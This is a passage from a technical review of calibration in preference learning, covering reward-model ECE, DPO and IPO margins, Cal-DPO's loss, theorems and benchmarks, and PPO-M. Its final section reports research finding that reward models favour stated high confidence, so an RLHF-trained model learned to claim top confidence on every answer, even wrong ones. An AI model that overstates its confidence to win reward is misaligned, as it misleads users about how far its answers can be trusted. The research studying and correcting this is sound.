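*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) formally defines calibration for predicted rankings, of which pairs are the simplest case. For pairs, this amounts to preference-probability calibration, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the right probability for each pair. If a model predicts 0.7 for two equally common kinds of pair, and raters prefer the first response 60% of the time in one kind and 80% in the other, the model is perfectly calibrated even though its prediction is off by 10 percentage points for every pair.

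### ECE when the chosen response comes first

ECE for a reward model uses the same bins as ECE for answers, but replaces confidence with the predicted preference probability and correctness with the rater's choice. Preference datasets usually store the chosen response before the rejected one, which can distort the result. If we compare the predicted probability that the first response wins with whether it did, the label is 1 in every row.

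If a model predicts that A wins with probability 0.7 in each of ten pairs, and raters choose A in seven of them, the model is perfectly calibrated on those pairs. The stored data puts the chosen response first, so seven rows have A first with a prediction of 0.7, and three have B first with a prediction of 0.3. All ten labels are 1, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Shen and colleagues explain that when ECE is computed this way, only a model that predicts every choice correctly and with certainty can have an ECE of zero.

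They fix this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with label 1 when the chosen response comes first and label 0 when it comes second.

| Predicted probability that the first response wins | Chosen response always first | Each pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 rows, 7 labelled 1 | 10 rows, 7 labelled 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 rows, 3 labelled 1 | 10 rows, 3 labelled 1 |
| ECE | 0.42 | 0 |

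An older alternative compares the probability the model gives its favoured response with how often raters prefer that response. It gives the same ECE, but its probabilities range only from 0.5 to 1. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this version for language models that judge other models' responses. It compares predicted and observed agreement with human choices in ten bins of equal size, excluding comparisons that either the human or the judge called a tie.

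As with confidence in answers, a constant prediction can have an ECE of zero. Here that prediction is 0.5, because half of the labels are 1 when the data include each pair in both orders. ECE and the Brier score can also rank methods differently. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested reward models on comparisons of simulated movements, and the method with the lowest ECE had the second-lowest Brier score.

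### Early measurements: mixed preferences and label noise

Researchers were checking the calibration of language reward models by 2022. Two later studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are small and weak by current standards. In the first, *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on five datasets whose raters had judged different qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality. A model trained on the mixture was often about as accurate as models trained on one dataset each, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was usually higher. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to over-rewarding, their term for giving some responses extreme rewards. The margin within a pair is then too large, though the order may still be right.

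They also proposed a training method that reweights the datasets within each batch to limit this effect. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, it reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.028 to 0.014, while accuracy stayed at about 72%. They then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses and fine-tuned a language model on its picks. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with the better-calibrated rewards in 45% of comparisons and the other in 32%.

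Picking the best of four responses depends only on the order of their rewards, so halving every reward would change the ECE but not the picks. The gain must therefore come from differences in how the two reward models ordered the responses, which happened to accompany the difference in ECE. Zeng and colleagues instead see the result as evidence that calibration matters for alignment.

Shen and colleagues found that worse labels improved calibration. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preferences. The expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 0.183 with no swaps to 0.086 with 30% of pairs swapped. At 30%, the 7-billion-parameter chat model they used kept about 94% of its peak accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

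If a share q of raters prefers A and we swap 30% of the labels at random, A wins in a share 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q of the new data. When all raters prefer A, that share is 0.7, and the best margin falls from infinity to 0.85. Swapping labels pulls every prediction toward 0.5, which helps a model whose margins were too large but adds no information about which pairs are contested. As the share of swapped labels approaches 50%, all predictions approach 0.5, and ECE cannot detect that they are uninformative.

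### Reward models in 2026

Recent reward models can have reasonably calibrated preference probabilities when developers select for calibration. *RewardUQ* trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, with each pair in both orders. ECE was below 0.1 for every method at the two model sizes it examined in detail, 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One method, which uses DPO's implicit reward, was about as well calibrated as the explicit reward models. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. These results are somewhat optimistic because *RewardUQ* had already excluded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on UltraFeedback's own validation data.

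Thies and colleagues evaluated reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. They converted the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options by dividing exp(reward) for each response by the sum over all four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in these categories makes a response completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. The benchmark's "preferred" response to such questions is the correct one, so this is where preference probabilities come closest to confidence in an answer.

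*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a much larger improvement in ECE. Its reward model assigns a response a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The predicted preference is the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response, and training minimizes the negative log of that probability. A second version also uses labels for the quality of each response, training the model to rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9.

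| Model (32 billion parameters) | Accuracy on RewardBench | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, the starting model | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal reward model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal reward model with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

The baseline is the plain language model, so the table does not show that ordinal ratings are better calibrated than Bradley–Terry rewards. This ECE also measures how well the ratings match the quality of a single response, rather than how well they predict how many raters would prefer it to another. It groups the ratings into the three quality levels and compares them with labels verified by GPT-4o and people. Because it concerns one response at a time, it is closer to confidence calibration than a pairwise check is, but a response must be more than correct to count as good.

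### Unlimited margins from single labels

In the 70% example, the margin settles at 0.85 because the loss averages over many raters, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If the single rater chose A, the pair's loss is −log σ(m), which is 0.36 at a margin of 0.85, 0.02 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. For the same reason, the weights of an ordinary logistic regression grow without limit when some combination of the inputs separates the two outcomes perfectly.

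A few more raters per pair would help less than one might expect. When 70% of all raters prefer A, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous 37% of the time, and five will be unanimous 17% of the time. Disagreement is also common in practice. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between raters for responses to general instructions.

In practice, margins stay finite because the model cannot treat each pair separately. If raters split 70 to 30 on many similar pairs, and the model can't predict which way each one went, its best prediction for all of them is 0.7. A large model that trains for long enough can memorize the individual labels instead. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* notes that DPO also loses a source of regularisation because it has no separate reward model, and that the trained model may end up always giving the same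 response.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows how large the margins can become. The paper tests Chinese-to-English translation models trained with DPO only on pairs in which one translation was clearly better. On held-out pairs of equally good translations, the average reward margin was close to zero, as it should be, but the standard deviations ranged from 7.9 to 13.2, so the models often strongly favored one of the two. A margin of 7.9 predicts that 99.96% of raters would prefer the same translation. When the training data also included tied pairs, margins on ties averaged less than 0.4 with a much smaller spread, while margins on clear pairs still averaged more than 2.3.

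Another remedy is to train on the share of raters who prefer each response rather than on a single winner. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) uses such soft preferences, which give each pair its own finite target for the reward margin. This works only if the share is estimated well.

### IPO's finite margin

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a finite target for the reward margin even when a pair of responses has only one preference label. It does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. It maximizes the probability that raters prefer the model's response to one from a fixed comparison model, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

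The preference probability replaces the reward. Because it lies between 0 and 1, the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1, so the KL term keeps its influence even when the raters are unanimous. Under Bradley–Terry, near-unanimous raters imply a very large difference in reward, which *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) says can dominate the KL term.

The resulting loss is a squared error:

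IPO loss = ( log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )².

The reward margin is β times the difference between the two log ratios, so IPO's loss is zero at a margin of exactly 1/2. Its loss is higher at a margin of 2 than at a margin of 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early experiment by Azar and colleagues on a simple artificial choice problem, where DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

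*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that a target of 1/2 for every pair is too high when the true margin is small and too low when it is large. That is correct for single labels. With many raters per pair, however, the targets average out. If a share q prefers A, the labels pull the margin toward 1/2 with weight q and toward −1/2 with weight 1 − q, and the expected loss is lowest at

m = q − 1/2.

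For q = 0.7, the margin m is 0.2. Apart from a constant factor, the IPO loss is the Brier score of the prediction p = m + 1/2. When A wins, the Brier score is (1 − p)² = (1/2 − m)², and when A loses, it is p² = (m + 1/2)². IPO therefore also uses a proper scoring rule for raters' choices, and its ideal solution for a pair is calibrated if we add 1/2 to the margin instead of applying σ. Applying σ to IPO margins makes the model look badly underconfident about preferences.

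| Share of raters who prefer A | Best DPO margin | Best IPO margin | σ of the IPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.5 | 62% |

With one label per pair, a model that memorizes its data still reaches a margin of 1/2, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 100%. IPO limits how far that mistake can move the model, but it doesn't recover the raters' 70%. Like DPO, IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that both probabilities can drift far from the reference model's while their ratio stays close to the reference ratio.

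### Preference collapse

A related failure concerns the model's response probabilities rather than its reward margins. In their work on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues describe preference collapse as a model favouring the chosen response more strongly than raters do:

π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) > P(y_w preferred to y_l).

If 70% of raters prefer A, a model has collapsed in this sense when it gives A more than 70% of the two responses' combined probability. This share generally differs from the predicted preference σ(m), which compares the trained model with the reference model and scales the result by β. The two are equal when β is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability.

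Preference collapse can therefore result from a margin that has grown too large because of single labels, or from a small β. A small β can cause collapse even when the margin is perfectly calibrated. With β at 0.1 and two responses that start out equally likely, a margin of 0.85 gives the chosen response over 99.9% of their combined probability. IPO can also produce collapse despite its finite margin, since at the same β its target for a single label gives the chosen response 99.3%.

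*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the IPO loss can reach zero while the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. The trained model then favours the chosen response less than most raters do.

Xiao and colleagues argue that collapse extends to pairs the model has not seen in training, and they use it to explain overconfidence on multiple-choice tests.

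## Cal-DPO: matching implicit rewards to a reward scale

Cal-DPO adds a term for the absolute level of the two responses' probabilities, which DPO and IPO do not constrain. Xiao and colleagues (a different group from the one that described preference collapse) designed it to stop DPO from making the chosen responses less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this side effect likelihood displacement. Training lowers the preference loss, but the average log probability of the chosen responses falls too, and the lost probability has to go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

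They found both kinds in simple experiments where each prompt contained a statement and the model replied with a single token to show whether it agreed. They trained three open models with DPO, using one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings, such as "yes". That displacement is benign because the meaning is the same, but anyone who measures the model's confidence by the token "Yes" alone would see a sharp drop.

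Displacement can happen because of how a model computes token probabilities. It multiplies a hidden state, which represents the text so far, by a vector for each token to get that token's logit. Suppose these vectors have a single component, which is 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower the hidden state. Lowering it by 1 reduces the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. This shifts the model from "Never" toward "No", as intended, but also makes "Yes" more likely.

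Razin and colleagues show that the risk grows as the hidden states of the two responses become more similar. The problem also affects full-length responses. When they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the chosen response.

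Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with mathematics and reasoning. In those tasks the chosen response is often the correct solution, so they argue that lowering its likelihood hurts accuracy.

### Scale calibration in search ranking

The term "scale calibration" comes from research on search engines, which sort documents by score. In *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) studied losses that depend only on score differences. One is −log σ(s_i − s_j), where document i is more relevant than document j. This loss has the same form as the DPO loss. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, adding a constant to every score changes neither the order nor the loss. These losses therefore don't fix the average score, which Yan and colleagues show can keep drifting as training continues.

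This is harmless if the scores are only used for sorting, but advertising systems also use them to predict how likely a user is to click on an advertisement. That prediction determines what the advertiser pays, so it has to be right in absolute terms. Yan and colleagues call a scoring function scale calibrated if some monotonic function of the score equals the expected label. For clicks, that function can be σ, so that σ(score) is the probability of a click. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this requirement in the same form as confidence calibration, with positive labels in place of correct answers.

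With other labels, such as reading time or relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, a scale-calibrated score is not a probability. In *Explain then Rank*, Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe scale calibration as an extension of confidence calibration to such quantities. Yan and colleagues warn against confusing their topic with "uncertainty calibration". Whether a scale-calibrated score indicates confidence thus depends on what the scale measures. In advertising, it measures how often people click, which the company can count.

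The simplest remedy in the 2022 paper adds a regression loss, which compares each score with its own label, to the ranking loss. Qin, Kar and colleagues (2023) caution in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* that the two losses are not necessarily compatible, so the combination may serve neither goal as well as it could. Xiao and colleagues cite the 2022 paper, and their loss also adds a regression loss to a ranking loss.

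### The Cal-DPO loss

Cal-DPO works with the log ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is DPO's implicit reward divided by β. Xiao and colleagues call it scale calibrated if

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) / β

for every prompt and response in the data, where r is the true reward. Most preference datasets record only which response won. For these, Xiao and colleagues set the reward to 1/2 for every chosen response and −1/2 for every rejected one. If a is the log ratio of the chosen response and b that of the rejected one, the full loss is

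Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(a − b) + (a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))².

The first term is the DPO loss without its β. The other two terms make up the calibration loss, which pulls each log ratio toward a target. At a β of 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5, so the chosen response should become about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response about 1/148 as likely.

The squared terms dominate training. At the start, when a and b are both zero, the gradient on each log ratio has magnitude 0.5 from the DPO term and 10 from the squared term. Once the log ratios reach 5 and −5, the DPO term's gradient is about 0.00005. Cal-DPO is therefore mostly a regression on fixed targets, with a small contribution from the DPO loss.

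Rearranging the calibration loss separates its effect on the margin from its effect on the level:

(a − 1/(2β))² + (b + 1/(2β))² = ½ (a − b − 1/β)² + ½ (a + b)².

The term with a − b is half of an IPO loss with twice the usual target. Only the other term, ½(a + b)², depends on the level of the log ratios, and it works against likelihood displacement. It is lowest when the chosen response gains as much log probability as the rejected one loses. For example, this term is 0 for log ratios of 1 and −1, but 8 for log ratios of −1 and −3, which have the same margin.

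Xiao and colleagues also add the calibration loss to IPO and to the hinge loss that they call SLiC, and name the results Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC. The hinge loss fits well because it reaches zero when the log ratios differ by 1/β, the same difference that minimizes the calibration loss. IPO's target is half as large, so the combined loss meets neither target. At a β of 0.1, IPO's target is 5 and the calibration loss's is 10, and their sum is lowest at 6.7.

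Cal-DPO's targets also conflict with preference-probability calibration. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and β is 0.1. The DPO term alone would be lowest where σ(a − b) is 0.7, with a and b now standing for the log ratios of A and B. The full loss, averaged over the raters' choices, is lowest at log ratios of about 1.86 and −1.86, where σ(a − b) is 0.98. Xiao and colleagues define the model's predicted preference as σ(a − b), so by their formula the ideal solution is badly overconfident about what raters will choose. Bradley–Terry applies σ to the difference between two rewards, but the calibrated log ratios are those rewards divided by β, so the difference between the log ratios matches the difference between the rewards only when β is 1.

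### The value of β in the experiments

A β of 0.1 is common for DPO, but the appendix to the Cal-DPO paper says that β "is typically small and set as 0.001 in our experiments". It also lists a search over 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.001, the targets are 500 and −500, so the chosen response should become e⁵⁰⁰ times more likely.

Most responses cannot reach this target. A response of 200 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.7, has a log probability of about −71. Even if training raised the probability of that response to 1, its log ratio would rise only to about 71. For such responses, the target only sets the direction in which training pushes the log ratio.

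A tiny β also weakens the protection against displacement. The margin part of the calibration loss initially pushes the log ratios apart with a gradient of 1,000, whereas the gradient of ½(a + b)² is only a + b. That sum would have to fall to several hundred below zero before the two gradients were comparable. Xiao and colleagues report that the chosen responses' implicit rewards stay positive and keep rising during Cal-DPO training on UltraFeedback and on Reddit summaries, unlike under DPO. This is evidence against displacement in those runs, but a reward can be positive and still be far from its target. Small values of β also usually worked better in their experiments, so good performance evidently does not require the model to get close to its targets.

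### The missing normaliser

Cal-DPO's definition has a further difficulty at any β. As in the derivation of DPO, the optimal policy's log ratios are

log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The definition leaves out log Z(x). If it held for every possible response, the model's probabilities would be π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), which sum to Z(x). Probabilities must sum to 1, so the definition can hold for every response only if Z(x) = 1.

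Suppose the reference model puts half of its probability on responses with reward 1/2 and half on responses with reward −1/2. At a β of 0.1,

Z = ½ e⁵ + ½ e⁻⁵ = cosh(5) ≈ 74.

| Responses | Share under the reference model | Cal-DPO target for the log ratio | Log ratio at the optimum | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1/2 | 50% | 5 | 0.69 | 99.995% |
| Reward −1/2 | 50% | −5 | −9.31 | 0.005% |

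Responses that together already have half of the probability can at most double their combined share, which is a log ratio of 0.69, so they can't all become 148 times as likely.

Rafailov and colleagues had already described this constraint. Of all the reward functions that lead to the same preferences, DPO's implicit reward is always the one for which Z is 1. A reward function that assigns 1/2 or −1/2 generally does not meet this condition. Rafailov and colleagues also note that some earlier RLHF work subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the normalising term from a single sample.

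More generally, the average log ratio of responses drawn from the reference model is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the trained model π differs from the reference model. Cal-DPO's two targets average to zero, so a model that differs from the reference model cannot meet them on average over fresh pairs drawn from the reference model.

The targets can still be met on long training responses if β isn't too small. The 200-token response from above has a probability of about 10⁻³¹ under the reference model. Making it 148 times likelier raises this to about 10⁻²⁹, which takes almost no probability from other responses and requires each token's probability to rise by only about 2.5%. A training set usually has two responses per prompt, but far more are possible, so a model can satisfy the definition on all of its training data while violating it almost everywhere else. The targets can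 be impossible to meet on short responses, since one that starts with a probability above 1/148 cannot become 148 times likelier.

*Cal-DPO* calls r the "ground-truth" reward, but with pairwise labels the values 1/2 and −1/2 are a convention. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. The version that Xiao and colleagues used takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. A rejected response gets −1/2 whether it was a close second or useless, and a chosen response gets 1/2 even if it contains a factual error. If the rewards were 1/2 and −1/2, the Bradley–Terry model would imply that 73% of raters prefer the chosen response in every pair.

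A regression on rewards can include the normaliser, Z. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For continuous rewards, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale was, so Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1), or about 2,200 when β is 0.1. At that β, the best possible response has a target log ratio of 2.3, or ten times its original probability, and only responses in roughly the top 23% should become more likely. These targets are consistent with probabilities that add up to 1, but they still describe how a response ranks according to a reward function, which need not depend on whether the response is true.

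### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues support Cal-DPO with two theorems about an idealised version of the loss, which averages over all the reference model's responses and uses their true rewards. They obtain the practical loss from this version by sampling two responses and letting β go to zero.

By the first theorem, minimizing the DPO-like term is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence KL(π_opt ‖ π), which is also the goal of imitating good responses with weights that grow with reward. Plain imitation raises the probability of every training response, even poor ones, whereas the theorem's form of the gradient lowers a response's probability when that probability is already too high. But the idealised term and weighted imitation differ only by a constant, so their exact gradients are equal. The extra lowering effect cancels when averaged over all responses, and matters only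 when training estimates the gradient from a few samples, as it does with pairs.

RLHF minimizes the divergence in the other direction, the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_opt). Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for producing responses that the optimal policy would almost never give, so it favours concentrating on a smaller set of high-reward responses. The second theorem states that the Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on this divergence, so a low loss would guarantee a policy close to the optimal one.

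The proof has a gap. Its general inequality sums squared errors over all responses, but the next step replaces this sum with an average weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so errors on responses that are rare under the reference model hardly count. Suppose two responses both have a reward of zero, and the reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a million. Because the rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference model. If the trained model raises the rare response to 50%, the reverse KL divergence is 6.2, but the idealised Cal-DPO loss is only 1.2, so the bound fails. Xiao and colleagues wanted to prevent this kind of drift toward unfamiliar responses.

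The missing normaliser also invalidates their conclusion from the theorem that Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF all reach the same optimal policy with enough data and a large enough model. In the example with Z = 74, the idealised loss is lowest when the low-reward responses have about 0.33% of the probability, while the optimal policy gives them 0.005%. Both policies strongly prefer the better responses, so the practical difference may be small.

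### Benchmark results

The argument for Cal-DPO therefore depends more on its results than on its theory. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback with Cal-DPO and several alternatives. These included Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a loss that raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance.

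| Benchmark (scores in %) | Before preference training | DPO | Best other method | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 3.21 | 10.49 | 13.32 (CPO) | 21.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.13 | 21.76 | 33.74 (SLiC) | 34.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.04 | 1.36 | 2.15 (CPO) | 2.42 |
| ARC (school science) | 58.28 | 61.26 | 62.01 (f-DPO) | 63.23 |
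| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 27.64 | 26.73 | 27.04 (CPO) | 28.38 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 41.09 | 43.27 | 42.39 (f-DPO) | 43.55 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.36 | 28.44 | 28.45 (CPO) | 29.78 |

Cal-DPO had the highest score on all seven benchmarks. The paper highlights relative gains over the best baseline of 63.1% on IFEval and 12.5% on MATH. The IFEval gain is also large in absolute terms, at 8.4 percentage points, but the MATH gain is only 0.27 points, or about 14 problems on a test of 5,000, and the model still fails nearly all of them. On GSM8K, Cal-DPO avoided the loss of accuracy that DPO caused. This fits the argument about displacement, but SLiC, which has no calibration term, avoided the loss almost as well.

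The results on human preference data are similar. GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's Reddit summaries to the dataset's chosen summaries in 59.4% of comparisons, against 58.9% for CPO and 57.6% for DPO. On Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the figures were 64.6%, 63.4% and 59.4%, in the same order. Cal-IPO also did better than IPO on these dialogues, and Cal-SLiC did better than SLiC.

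One experiment used a known reward, a classifier's log odds that a film review is positive. Cal-DPO's average reward was 0.645, compared with 0.617 for DPO. The experiment was well suited to measuring how closely the implicit rewards matched the true ones, but Xiao and colleagues report only the average reward and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the generated text is to another model. The paper tests whether calibrated rewards make better models, but it doesn't measure their effect on confidence with ECE, a Brier score or any other metric.

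### A controlled comparison

Independent comparisons are valuable because papers that propose a method usually also choose the settings for the methods they compare it with. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants on preference pairs built from GSM8K's training problems, using five random seeds per method. Cal-DPO averaged 52.2% accuracy (standard deviation 1.6 points), and DPO averaged 49.8% (standard deviation 2.3 points).

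The difference of 2.4 points has a p-value of 0.093, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 and far above the threshold of 0.0026 that Li used to correct for 19 comparisons. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. With five runs per method and such a strict threshold, only very large effects could have reached significance, and even the best variant's lead of 4.1 points over DPO did not. The results are compatible with a modest benefit from Cal-DPO, but they give little reason to expect gains as large as the 13 points over DPO that Xiao and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

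The study has other limitations as evidence about Cal-DPO. Li used default settings for each variant instead of tuning them. After fixing a bug that had kept the seeds from changing the order of the training data, Li retrained five methods, but not Cal-DPO. The results at 1.5 billion parameters also may not carry over to larger models. SimPO was the worst of the main methods at that size but the best at 7 billion, where Li did not test Cal-DPO.

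Li lists Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45, but that may be a misreading. With a β of 0.1, the full Cal-DPO loss starts at 50.7. A final loss of 10 would mean the log ratios were still about 2.2 short of their targets of 5 and −5, and a loss of 45 would mean they had barely moved. If Li's implementation follows the original loss with this β, these values show only that the model's rewards were far from calibrated. Cal-DPO's accuracy was still slightly higher than DPO's.

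### Reward calibration by rescaling gradients

In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) address likelihood displacement by changing how strongly each training step pushes on the chosen and rejected responses. They call this "reward calibration", but the method does not set a target or scale for the rewards.

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A preference loss raises the chosen response with some strength d_w and lowers the rejected one with some strength d_l. After a small step, the log probabilities change in proportion to

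chosen: d_w ‖s_w‖² − d_l ⟨s_w, s_l⟩

rejected: d_w ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l ‖s_l‖².

The product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. It is usually positive, because the two responses answer the same prompt and share much of their language. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore tends to lower the probability of the chosen one too.

In DPO the two strengths are equal. Suppose both are 1, the gradients have lengths 1 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, which makes their inner product 1.6. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and that of the rejected response by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. The margin grows, but both responses become less likely.

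Chen and colleagues derive the range of d_w/d_l in which the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise. If ρ is the cosine, it is

ρ ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ ‖s_w‖).

In the example, the range runs from 1.6 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 is below it. The wrapper rescales the two gradients to move the ratio to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Here that value is 2, so the wrapper multiplies d_w by √2 and divides d_l by √2. The chosen response then rises by 0.28 and the rejected one falls by 0.57. The value of the loss stays the same, so the wrapper works with many preference losses. To save computation, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the model's output layer and smooth them over training steps.

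In the experiments, the wrapper mainly improved runs that had failed without it. With DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised the average score over six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4%. But the DPO run without it had scored 22.7% on ARC, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. For methods that already worked on the same model, such as SimPO, the average changed by less than half a point. With DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average rose from 44.8% to 45.3%.

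Cal-DPO keeps the chosen response from losing probability, but this does not make that probability accurate, because it does the same whether the response's answer is right or wrong. The paper's benchmark accuracies and win rates do not measure how the model's confidence changes.

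## Reward calibration aimed at stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, also propose a "reward calibration", but theirs aims to make a model's verbalized confidence match its accuracy. They suspected that RLHF makes models overstate their confidence because reward models give higher scores to responses that sound certain. If adding "Confidence: 10" raises the reward of any answer, a model trained on that reward will learn to add it to wrong answers too.

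### Reward models' bias toward high confidence

To test this, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a prompt that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. In two of the comparisons, the responses were identical except for this score. The table gives the results for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, before and after they retrained it with a method called PPO-M.

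| Comparison | Response counted | Higher score before PPO-M | Higher score after PPO-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen or rejected response, no confidence stated | Chosen | 83% | 82% |
| Same chosen response, high or low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 64% |
| Same rejected response, high or low confidence | High confidence | 94% | 38% |
| Chosen response with low confidence or rejected one with high confidence | Chosen | 48% | 69% |

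The 94% for rejected responses is better evidence of bias than the 97%, because high confidence can be appropriate for a good response. In the last comparison, the stated confidence scores reduced the original model's agreement with the preference labels to chance. Every other reward model tested had some bias toward high confidence, including a DPO model whose implicit rewards served as the scores. The bias was weaker without the prompt asking for confidence.

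One training run suggests that this bias can make a model severely overconfident. Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and asked for confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. When the trained model answered GSM8K's mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, its accuracy was 0.1046 and its ECE was 0.8954. These add up to exactly 1, and AUROC was 0.5, as we would expect if the model stated a confidence of 10 for every answer.

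### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

PPO-M changes the reward model before reinforcement learning starts. It turns each preference pair into four responses by giving both the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. If R is the reward, the loss is

PPO-M loss = −log σ(R(y_w, high) − R(y_w, low)) − log σ(R(y_l, low) − R(y_l, high)).

The first term rewards high confidence in the chosen response, and the second rewards low confidence in the rejected one. Suppose a rejected response gets a reward of 2 with "Confidence: 9" and 1 with "Confidence: 2". The second term is then −log σ(−1), or 1.31. If training reverses the two rewards, the term falls to 0.31.

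Neither term compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so PPO-M needs a reward model that can already distinguish them. Adding the usual preference loss did not help, and it raised ECE on all six test datasets when the model answered directly.

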